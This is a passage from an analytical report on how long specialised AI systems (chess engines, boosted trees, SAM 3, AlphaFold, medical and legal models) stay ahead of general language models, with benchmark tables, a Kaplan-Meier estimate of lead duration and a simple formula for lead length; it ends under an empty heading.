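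General models seem to be behind at chess because they lack practice and a way to search, not because of their design. In the same paper, the researchers trained a Llama-type network as a chess specialist, and they estimate its rating at 2630, higher than about 90% of human grandmasters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model combined with search reached grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than engines usually do. These studies cover only chess, so they don't show how far general models are behind in Go.

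### Prediction from tables

Banks, hospitals and factories often need to predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Boosted trees have been the standard method for decades. They combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on this kind of task. They gave it a table with the answers filled in for some rows and asked it to predict the rest without tools. They scored it as follows:

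score = (accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer) / (accuracy of the best classical method − accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer)

Claude's average score over 11 datasets was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means doing as well as always giving the most common answer and 1 means matching the best classical method. For example, if the most common answer is right 60% of the time and the best classical method is right 90% of the time, a model that is right 72.6% of the time scores 0.42.

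The researchers first had to exclude datasets that Claude had memorised. To find them, they removed every row with one particular answer from the examples, then asked for predictions on those rows. A method that learns only from the table can't give an answer that isn't in its examples, so it should score zero. All eight classical methods scored zero, but Claude recovered the missing answers almost perfectly on two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer.

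The researchers then tested possible reasons for Claude's poor performance. Rounding the numbers made no difference, and neither did asking for fewer predictions at a time. Claude could also read the tables properly. When the researchers put the correct answer in one of up to 60 columns, Claude usually found and copied it.

Claude's predictions got worse as the number of columns increased, while the classical methods did as well or better. Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of columns by replacing the original ones with random weighted sums of them, which kept much of the information. With 16 or more columns, Claude was usually no better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers don't claim to know why, but the results suggest that Claude can read many numbers without being able to combine them into an accurate prediction.

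The strongest specialist may now be TabPFN, a neural network trained entirely on invented tables. It takes in the completed rows and predicts the missing answers in a single pass. Prior Labs claims in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that on tables of up to a million rows, the latest version beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs makes TabPFN, so independent confirmation would help. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not include TabPFN in their comparison, but Claude was already well behind older methods.

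Language models do have an advantage when there are very few completed rows to learn from, because they can draw on knowledge of the subject from their training. Rezaee reports that this advantage fades as the number of examples grows. The paper introducing Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, reported that the model beat both boosted trees and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points. This claim held up poorly when other researchers found that some of the test data had leaked into the model's training data. They also found that its base model, further trained to follow instructions but not on tables, reached 92% of its accuracy.

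### Images

In 2025, specialised systems were clearly ahead on standard image tasks. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and other general models on six of these tasks. Most models could only answer in text, so the researchers broke each task into small questions. To locate a sheep, for example, they divided the picture into nine parts, asked which contained any of the sheep, discarded the rest and repeated the process on what remained.

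This method is less precise than marking pixels directly, so the researchers also imposed the same restrictions on the specialists. In the table below, higher is better.

| Task | Specialist | Specialist with the same restrictions | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify photographs | 90.9 | – | 77.2 (GPT-4o) |
| Locate objects | 91.3 | 90.1 | 60.6 (GPT-4o) |
| Label each pixel by type of object | 65.5 | 60.6 | 44.9 (GPT-4o) |
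| Mark all the pixels of one object | 80.9 | 72.4 | 59.1 (GPT-4o) |
| Estimate depth (distance from the camera) | 79.5 | 57.6 | 46.7 (o4-mini) |

The restrictions account for about two-thirds of the gap on the depth task, but much less of the gap on the other tasks. The sixth task was to judge which way each surface faces, and several general models confused left with right or up with down.

By 2026 some general models could give their answers as images. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, asked image generators to paint an object white on a black background, shade a picture by distance or put a red dot on every object to be counted. For counting, they also tested chat models, which gave a number. They used 500 examples from each test and did not train the models further.

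| Task | Best specialist | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth indoors (error, lower is better) | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Depth on roads (error, lower is better) | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Mark an object from a plain description | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Mark an object that takes reasoning to identify | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Mark objects in manga drawings | 18.0 | 55.9 |
| Count objects (average error, lower is better) | 16.7 | 4.4 |

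General models did best on unusual pictures and on requests that needed reasoning. The segmentation specialists (systems that mark which pixels belong to an object) did very badly on manga. The best depth scores among general models, both indoors and on roads, came from Qwen-Edit-2511, whose developers had included depth examples in its training. The next-best general models had errors of 11.2% indoors and 16.9% on roads, so specialists were still well ahead of general models not known to have been trained on the task. Specialists were also much faster. Depth Anything V2 processed 828 images a minute on one chip, compared with 1.5 for Qwen-Edit.

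Training a general image model on these tasks can close much of the gap. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long et al., 2026) describes Vision Banana, a version of Google's Nano Banana Pro trained with a small amount of added image-analysis data. Vision Banana beat SAM 3, Meta's segmentation specialist, by 69.9 to 65.2 at labelling street scenes. On depth estimation, it averaged 0.929 over four datasets, compared with 0.918 for the specialist Depth Anything 3, though Depth Anything 3 did better on two of the four.

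Specialists usually still scored higher when their training data came from the same collection as the test. SAM 3 scored 54.1 on a large test of marking individual objects, while Vision Banana scored 47.5 with help from a second general model. On street scenes, a specialist trained for that dataset scored 84.2, far above both SAM 3 and Vision Banana. But on a test of marking objects that take reasoning to identify, Vision Banana scored 79.3 with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the better of two specialists trained on that test's data scored 65.0.

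Whether Vision Banana counts as a general model is debatable. It still generates pictures about as well as the original model, so the extra training did not make it much more specialised. But Di and colleagues note that it is not publicly accessible, and its developers ran the tests themselves.

### How long these leads have lasted

| Field | Leading specialist and start of its lead | Latest evidence on general models | Minimum lead |
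|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | AlphaFold, 2021 | Close to random without tools, November 2026 | About 5 years |
| Weather | GraphCast, November 2023 | No language-model agent matches the specialists, August 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| Chess | Engines, which first beat a world champion in a match in 1997 | Best model tested rated about 758, December 2025 | 28 years |
| Tables | Boosted trees, the standard method for decades | Claude Opus 4.6 well behind, August 2026 | At least 20 years |
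| Segmentation | SAM 3, November 2025 | Vision Banana ahead on some tests, April 2026 | Ended after 5 months on those tests |

The figures for chess and tables overstate how long specialised systems have stayed ahead of general models, because for most of that time there were no general models to compete with. The protein and weather figures are more informative, though both are based partly on indirect evidence. The five-month figure for segmentation holds only if Vision Banana counts as a general model.

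### When a general model uses a specialist

Most of these tests did not allow general models to use tools. In practice, a general model can call a specialised system, and the user may never know a second system was involved.

SAM 3 is a well-measured example. In one set-up, a general model works out what the user is asking for, then calls SAM 3 to mark the object. On a test that requires reasoning, Di and colleagues found that this combination scored 60.7 when the general model was a small version of Qwen3-VL and 62.5 when it was a larger one. Gabeur and colleagues report 77.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. The two studies used different procedures, but the gap suggests that much of the performance on this test comes from the general model.

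When the request is simple, SAM 3 contributes far more than the general model. On a large test of marking individual objects, with each model working alone, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and Gemini 2.5 scored 13.0. SAM 3 reached 61.2 when paired with a version of Llama 3.2 trained to judge whether the object was in the picture.

A general model can also build a specialised system for a single job. If a user gives it a table and lets it run code, it can write a short program that trains boosted trees to make the predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not allow code, so they have no score for this approach. On their scale, a program that trained the best classical method for each dataset would score 1 by definition, compared with 0.42 for Claude's own predictions. A real model would probably score somewhat below 1, because it could choose the wrong method or make mistakes in the training.

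Developers can go further and build the specialist into the general model. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, and SimpleFold, a protein-folding model. When a user asks for a protein's structure, Qwen activates SimpleFold, which works from Qwen's internal representation of the protein. The combination scored 0.64 on CASP16, about three times as high as the chat models but slightly below the 0.68 that a version of SimpleFold scored without Qwen. In an earlier version with a smaller folding component, starting that component from random settings instead of its specialist training cut the score on FoldBench from 0.67 to 0.27. The protein training also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

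On one reading of these cases, the specialised system has lost its independent role. The user deals only with the general model, which controls when the specialised system is used and could use a competitor's instead. A company that used to sell a finished product to doctors or engineers would then be selling a component, probably for less money.

Rezaee distinguishes between replacing a specialist and "orchestration", in which a language model chooses and directs specialised tools. He argues that orchestration doesn't show that language models can do the specialised computation, because the tools still do it. When a specialised system is no longer visible, the specialisation has often moved to another part of the larger system.

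The second reading is better for measuring capability, because performance falls sharply without SAM 3 or SimpleFold. The first reading is more useful for predicting who will earn money from the work, and it is strongest when the general model can build the specialist itself. Boosted trees are a public method, so a general model that trains them reliably could take over much of the work of a company that sells predictions from them. The company would then need something the general model can't easily reproduce, such as private data or a better method.

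## How long does a lead usually last, and is the time getting shorter?

When a specialised system loses its lead to general models, it usually does so within a year. General models have ended 13 of the leads in the table below, ten of them in less than nine months. But five leads have not ended, some after decades, so counting only the finished leads understates how long a lead typically lasts.

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures specialists' leads across many fields, though a brief search could easily have missed one. The nearest thing is an argument about a single field in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists. It discusses ConfliBERT, a specialised model for text about political conflict. When ConfliBERT was built, the best general model of the same kind had been trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. A recent successor to that general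 model, ModernBERT, was trained on 2 trillion, so general training now covers much more of the field's vocabulary. The guide predicts that pretraining on a field's own text will become less and less worthwhile, but it does not measure how long leads last.

### The cases in one table

Each lead in the table starts when the specialist was published. Leads that had not ended by the last test are assumed to continue to December 2026. SAM 3 has two rows because it lost its lead on one image task and kept it on another.

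| Field | Specialist | Published | General model that caught up | Date | Months | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | BloombergGPT | March 2023 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Translation | Tower | 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0 or less | Yes |
| Translation | Tencent's model | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0 or less | Yes |
| Law | Harvey Tenet | August 2026 | A model already ahead | August 2026 | 0 or less | Yes |
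| Office work | Ultramarine 1 Flash | 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 0 or less | Yes |
| Grid puzzles | Land's system | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Medicine | Med-PaLM | December 2022 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Mathematics | AI co-mathematician | May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | at most 4 | Revised version |
| Medicine | Med-Gemini | April 2024 | o1-preview | September 2024 | at most 4.5 | Yes |
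| Programming | o1-ioi | September 2024 | o3 | February 2025 | 5 | Yes |
| Images (street scenes) | SAM 3 | November 2025 | Vision Banana | April 2026 | 5 | Yes |
| Medicine | Med-PaLM 2 | May 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | November 2023 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Translation (major languages) | NLLB | July 2022 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 | Yes, with a smaller NLLB |
| Law | Harvey's 2024 systems | August 2024 | o3 | April 2025 | about 8 | Yes |
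| Mathematics | Minerva | June 2022 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | at most 8.5 | Yes |
| Mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | July 2024 | OpenAI and Google models | July 2025 | 12 | No, next year's problems |
| Programming | AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | o1 | December 2024 | 12 | No, other contests |
| Programming | AlphaCode | February 2022 | o1-preview | September 2024 | 31 | No, other contests |
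| Images (individual objects) | SAM 3 | November 2025 | None | – | at least 13 | Yes |
| Weather | GraphCast | November 2023 | None | – | at least 37 | No direct test |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold | 2021 | None | – | at least 60 | Tested against ESMFold |
| Tables | Boosted trees | Decades ago | None | – | at least 240 | Yes |
| Chess | Engines | 1997 | None | – | at least 348 | Tested against a weakened engine |

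Some specialists are missing because their leads can't be dated. The clinical tools and the Lean prover Aleph were both ahead in mid-2026, but it isn't clear when their leads began. The lead held by Harvey's custom case-law model of 2024 has no clear end date.

A long lead can also end abruptly. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. The previous version had scored 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic claims the model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, in an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Because the claim covers only most of these systems, a specialist may still be ahead, so this is not yet a crossover.

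Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for approved users, accurately modelled 28 of 34 capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies. Mythos 5.2 may have used specialised folding software, in which case AlphaFold still leads. Without such software, the result would be remarkable, because chat models without tools predict protein structures little better than chance.

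### Why the finished leads give too low an average

The 13 finished leads lasted 8.3 months on average, with a median of 6.4 months. Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out leads that haven't ended, which are more likely to be long ones. For example, AlphaCode led for 31 months, and a specialised system published in 2025 could not have led for that long yet.

Adding the standing leads at their current length doesn't solve the problem. The average jumps to about 45 months, mainly because of chess engines and boosted trees, which had no general rivals for a long time. The standing leads will also all end up longer than the table shows, if only slightly.

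Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It counts each standing lead for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops it from the calculation, without assuming that it ended. The formula is:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the estimated share of leads that last longer than t months. The product has one factor for each duration, up to t, at which a lead ended. In each factor, d is the number of leads that ended at that duration, and n is the number that had lasted at least that long and were still under observation.

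Excluding the five systems that never led leaves 18 leads. The shortest lasted 0.3 months, so the share that lasted longer is 17/18, or 94%. The next shortest of the remaining 17 lasted 2.6 months, so the share becomes 17/18 × 16/17, or 89%. The rest of the calculation works the same way, treating the "at most" figures as exact.

| Months | Leads still observed (n) | Leads that ended (d) | Share lasting longer |
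|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 1 | 94% |
| 2.6 | 17 | 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 83% |
| 4.5 | 15 | 1 | 78% |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 67% |
| 6.4 | 12 | 1 | 61% |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 50% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 1 | 44% |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 33% |
| 31 | 5 | 1 | 27% |

Between the last two rows, n falls from eight to five. Two of those three leads ended. The third, SAM 3's, still stands but has lasted only 13 months, so it can't be used to estimate what happens at 31 months.

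The share falls to half at 8 months, which is therefore the estimated median lead. The median for finished leads alone is 6.4 months. If the five systems that never led count as zeros, the median is 6.4 months including leads that are still standing and just under 5 months without them. All these medians come from simple arithmetic on a small, hand-picked sample, and no published study reports them.

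The estimate of 8 months assumes that the standing leads lasted until December 2026, but it stays the same if each lead counts only up to the last test. However, it is based on only 18 leads. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 31 months.

The leads also vary widely around the median. On this estimate, about a quarter last longer than 31 months, all in fields where the data is not ordinary text. A specialised legal or medical system will probably stay ahead for less than 8 months, while a weather model should stay ahead for far longer.

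### How the choice of cases affects the answer

The sample is not random, and the choice of specialists affects the result more than anything in the formula. Medicine has three rows, all for Google models, while in chess one row covers every engine since 1997. If each field were limited to one lead, the median would be 31 months using the longest lead in each field and 8 months using the shortest.

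The length of a lead also depends on how narrow a system can be and still count as a specialist. The lead in finance looks short because the only row is for BloombergGPT. But a small classifier had already scored about 95 on the headlines test, well ahead of GPT-4, and a row for it would show a lead of unknown length.

The sample may well contain too few long leads. BloombergGPT became a standard example because Bloomberg had spent so much on it and GPT-4 beat it so soon, whereas a small system that stays ahead for years in one factory attracts much less attention.

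Publication bias has the opposite effect, because developers are more likely to publish a specialist that wins. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), a typical example, describes a model with 14 billion parameters that beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 4.8 percentage points on questions that require linking three to five facts. The margin grew from 3.8 points for three facts to 5.8 for five.

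But Gemini 3.1 Pro was not the strongest general model when the paper came out in May 2026. It was seven points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been out for a month, on Epoch AI's general capability scale. The specialist may therefore have had a smaller lead than the paper suggests, or none. Later general models may never be tested on the same benchmark, in which case the lead's end date will be unknown and it can't be included in a table like the one above.

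Some leads probably look shorter than they were because of contamination. Each new general model could have been trained on public tests such as MedQA and MATH, while the specialist's published score stayed fixed. This affects the medical and mathematical rows most and the olympiad rows least, because olympiads use new problems every year.

### Are leads getting shorter?

Leads that began in 2024 or later do look shorter.

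| | Began before 2024 | Began in 2024 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Finished leads | 6 | 7 |
| Median of finished leads | 8.3 months | 5 months |
| Standing leads | 4 | 1 |
| Kaplan-Meier median | 12 months | 5 months |

However, the sample is too small to establish a trend. Pairing each older finished lead with each newer one gives 42 pairs, and the older lead is longer in 31 of them, counting each tie as half a pair. If there were no trend, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

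The comparison is also biased towards finding a trend. A lead that began after May 2024 can't have lasted 31 months by December 2026, so Med-Gemini, published in April 2024, is the only specialist in the newer group that has had time to match AlphaCode's 31-month lead. The Kaplan-Meier estimate corrects for this only if the table includes the recent leads that are still ongoing, and the table omits at least two, the clinical tools' and Aleph's. The older group is biased towards long leads, since all four of its ongoing leads were included because they are famous for lasting.

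Progress in general models is a better reason to expect shorter leads. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number for each model. GPT-4 scores about 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162.

Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, based on data up to 1 September 2026. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch estimated each rate by fitting a straight line through the models that set a record in that group, which were 13 reasoning models and 10 others.

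In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, before the first reasoning models, and estimated that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The analysis used scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that those from before 2023 are very uncertain. The two analyses give different dates and rates, but both suggest that the pace roughly doubled.

A specialist with a lead equivalent to 7 points on the index would keep it for 14 months if general models improved by 6 points a year, but for only 6 months if they improved by 14 points a year. Real leads won't shrink so predictably, because the index averages many benchmarks and general models improve faster on some than on others. Specialists also benefit from this faster progress when their developers start from newer base models. Leads in text-based fields have therefore probably become shorter,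 but nobody has measured by how much. The index can't be used to estimate leads in fields such as weather forecasting, where general models have hardly begun to compete.

### How quickly general models overtake one another

The best general model loses its lead much faster than most specialists do. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders from then until June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest of these, at 98 days. A specialist with a lead of 8 months would typically stay ahead through about five changes of leader.

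*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, attributes the faster turnover to fiercer competition, with smaller and more frequent improvements. That seems right, so the seven-week figure is a poor measure of how fast general models are improving. If two laboratories take turns releasing small updates, the lead can change every month without much progress.

Epoch also counts any increase as a change of leader, however small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by about a third of a point in the September data, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Revisions to the index can also change the order. Epoch's July 2026 analysis named GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader and counted its lead only up to the latest data, which makes it a standing lead of the kind the Kaplan-Meier method handles. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 was slightly ahead, so GPT-5.5 Pro had already lost the lead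 on 9 June.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 with the past leaders of the index, and found an average lag of four months, counting a statistical tie as catching up. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

The six-month figure fits better with the rest of Epoch's data. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The true lag may be longer, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a shorter lag using a different index, from Artificial Analysis, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months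 earlier.

The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber security. A company that builds a specialised system on an open-weight model therefore has to make up roughly four to seven months of general progress before it has any lead.

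## Why do some leads vanish in months and others last?

How long a lead lasts depends on how much the specialised training adds and how fast general models gain the same ability. In fields that work mainly with text, specialised training usually adds about as much as general models gain in a year or so. General training includes very little of the relevant data in fields such as protein structure, so general models have hardly begun to catch up there.

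### What specialised training adds

The best way to measure the effect of specialised training is to compare a specialist with the general model its developers started from. The two have the same size and design, so any difference in performance comes from the extra training. Most of these comparisons are in medicine.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 5 against the published conclusion. The test included Google's general model Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma, both with 27 billion parameters.

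| What the model had to work with | Gemma | MedGemma | Gain from medical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| The title, with prompts to reason in steps | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| The abstracts of all the pooled studies | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Abstracts from a search, five per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts from a search, ten per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |

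Giving Gemma the right abstracts raised its score by 0.81, twice the largest gain from medical training. When both models had those abstracts, MedGemma's advantage shrank to 0.14, within the margin of error of about 0.2 on each score. Ha and colleagues conclude that supplying documents largely cancels the benefit of medical training, although the gap of 0.31 with five abstracts per query makes that less clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, scored 2.90 without any documents, more than MedGemma scored with every relevant abstract.

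Medical training also didn't lead MedGemma to reject bad evidence. When the researchers reversed the findings in the abstracts, both models repeated the false findings and scored about 1.

Specialised training can even make a model worse at the field's own language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* reports that UltraMedical, the medical Llama, scored lower than its general counterpart on two tests of jargon. On choosing the right definition of a term, UltraMedical scored 74.1% and the general model 76.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The gap was clearer on judging whether a word was jargon at all, where UltraMedical scored 53.1% and the general model 58.8%. UltraMedical got 368 of those questions wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had mistaken an ordinary word for jargon. It seems to have kept the underlying knowledge, because turning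 down the parts of its network that led it to label too many words as jargon closed the gap.

In medical imaging, a specialised model's lead depends on whether its training included the right kind of image. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models on 12 public datasets of scans, tissue slides, skin photographs and eye images. Without further training, the medical models had an advantage on the kinds of image they had been trained on, though not on every dataset. After some light training for each task, in some cases just of a small classifier added to the unchanged model, the general models often matched or beat the best medical models.

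That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the general models had been lightly trained on the task and the medical models had not. But it reflects a choice hospitals face, since light training is much cheaper than building a medical model. For unfamiliar kinds of image, Zhong and colleagues gave both groups the light training, and the general models still frequently matched or beat the medical models.

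Specialised training seems to help small models most. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained three general models on 5.1 billion words of German medical text. They then averaged each trained model's weights with those of the original model to restore its ability to follow instructions.

| Model | Average on four German medical tests, before | After |
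|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9% | 74.9% |

Medical training closed about half the gap between Qwen2.5 and the general 24-billion-parameter model, which is three times its size. An AI judge preferred the smaller model's answers 31% of the time, up from 9% before the training, but the larger model still won most comparisons. Medical training also raised the larger model's test scores by three points, but the judge preferred the answers it gave before that training.

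An earlier study, *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025), reached a more encouraging result for large specialists. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5 at each of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages and the other on the 8.4 billion tokens that dealt with law, repeated seven times so that both copies used the same amount of computation. They then measured how much probability each model gave to the right answers in Brazil's bar exam.

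The legal model did better than the general model at every size. It also needed less training to reach its best score, and this advantage grew with size. The smallest general model needed 1.6 times as much training as its legal counterpart to reach its best score, and the largest needed 4.3 times as much. The researchers had expected the advantage to shrink with size, because a larger model has more room for both general and specialised knowledge.

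The two studies reach different conclusions about large models partly because they make different comparisons. Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared legal training with an equal amount of extra general training, while Doll and colleagues compared a medical model with the same model before its medical training. A large model may gain more from a billion words of legal text than from a billion words of general text, yet gain little from either.

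#### Comparisons between unrelated models

Comparisons of specialists with unrelated general models are harder to interpret. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The models had to read evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The four science models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for the 24 general models. The best science model scored 29.0%, and the best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%.

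These results show that a laboratory would do better with Gemini 4 Argon than with any of the four science models, at least on questions like these. They don't show that science training is useless, because a newer and larger model can do better even if science training helps a great deal. All four science models come from a single family, Intern, and one has only 35 billion parameters. The general group includes some of the most capable models of autumn 2026, whose developers probably used far more computation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from those of size, training and settings. To do that, they would have had to test each science model against its own base model.

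### Why specialists forget

Forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many skills. If the new training material is all medical text, nothing in it penalises the model for getting worse at history or following instructions. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in some of the old material, or by training a small set of added weights, as Harvey did with Tenet.

Average scores can hide forgetting. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions right before specialised training and 60 right afterwards. It may still have lost 12 answers and gained 12 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted changes question by question and subtracted those that guessing would produce. With four options per question, guessing explains about 5 of the 12 losses:

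losses from guessing = (share wrong before / 3) × share wrong after = (0.4 / 3) × 0.4 ≈ 0.05

The other 7 are real losses, although the model may still hold some of the knowledge and merely fail to use it.

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 combinations of models and training. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting, which was worse in the mathematical models and milder in larger ones. Some of the damage was to basic habits, so a coding model might answer a question about a US president and then go on to write code.

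Merging a specialist with its original model is a popular remedy, but Harmon and colleagues found it unreliable. After training and merging, one of the German medical models, the small Mistral, mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original.

When specialised training makes a model forget general skills, its lead shortens because most professional work needs those skills too. A legal model that knows more case law but follows instructions less carefully may write worse memos than the general model it was built from. Recent specialised models such as Tenet appear to have largely avoided this problem, so it probably explains more of the disappointing results from 2023 to 2025 than of those from 2026.

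### A simple model of how long a lead should last

A short formula shows why a useful amount of specialised training often buys only a few months. It is a rough model devised for this comparison, not a published result. It measures ability in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The formula has three inputs:

- *M* is what specialisation is worth in the field. If *M* is 10, the specialist does as well in its field as a general model with ten times the effective compute of the specialist's base.
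- *B* is the frontier's advantage over the specialist's base when the specialist comes out. If the base is itself a frontier model, *B* is 1.
- *g* is the factor by which the frontier's effective compute grows each year.

If the base has effective compute *E*, the specialist performs like a general model with *M* × *E*. The frontier starts at *B* × *E* and reaches *B* × *E* × *g*ᴸ after *L* years. The lead ends when these are equal, so *M* = *B* × *g*ᴸ. Solving for *L* gives:

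*L* = ln(*M* / *B*) / ln(*g*)

#### What specialisation is worth

The value of 10 for *M* comes from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta released in 2023 after training it on 500 billion tokens of code. Malaquias Junior and colleagues note that the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama matched the 70-billion-parameter general Llama 2 on coding. Meta trained both sizes of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so training the larger one took about ten times as much computation.

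Other estimates range from about 4 to 50, but neither extreme measures *M* exactly. The low figure, 4.3, comes from the Brazilian bar exam. It counts only the extra training, not the much larger original training of Qwen2.5. It also compares each model at its best score, and the general model's was worse than the legal model's.

The high figure comes from Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026). In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, they divided a large collection of web text into 16 subject areas. They trained a model on all of it for a while, then made 16 copies and kept training each copy on one area. They estimate that a single general model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the set of specialists. But their models had at most 2.7 billion parameters, and small models have less capacity to learn many subjects at once than large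 ones. They also found that larger models needed more shared training before splitting became worthwhile.

#### How fast the frontier grows

A reasonable central value for *g* is 15, the product of two yearly growth factors estimated in 2024, taken here as 5 and 3. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of almost 3 a year.

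The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a halving every 5 months to one every 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. So *g* could be anywhere from 9 to 26, even if computation grows exactly fivefold. Both estimates mostly describe pretraining, so they miss much of what reasoning training has added since late 2024.

The table shows the resulting lead in months when *B* is 1.

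| Value of specialisation (*M*) | *g* = 9 | *g* = 15 | *g* = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 21 | 17 | 14 |

With the central values, the formula gives a lead of about 10 months. That is close to the 8-month median for the leads in the previous section, but it only weakly supports the formula, because plausible inputs give anything from 5 to 21 months.

Improving a specialised system does little to extend its lead. If *g* is 15, doubling *M* adds only about three months, because effective compute at the frontier doubles in about that time. A company that makes its specialised training ten times as valuable extends its lead by about ten months.

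#### The cost of an older base

Each month that the base model trails the frontier shortens the specialist's lead by a month, whatever the values of *M* and *g*. Open-weight models usually trail by four to seven months, so *M* must be about 2.5 to 5 before a specialist built on one has any lead.

BloombergGPT is an extreme case. OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 85 times as many as Bloomberg used. If *B* is 85 and *M* is 10, the formula gives a lead of about minus nine months, so the frontier would have reached BloombergGPT's level before Bloomberg published.

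The measured figure was minus half a month, because GPT-4 had only just come out. The formula assumes that general models improve smoothly, but users get the improvement in jumps, when a laboratory releases a new model. Comparing raw computation also ignores any difference in the quality of the two companies' algorithms and data. Still, no plausible value of *M* would have made up for a factor of 85.

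### Where the model breaks down

AlphaFold has been ahead of general models for about five years. With *g* at 15, a five-year lead would require specialisation to be worth a factor of about 760,000. That seems implausible, so the formula probably doesn't apply to protein structure.

#### Missing data

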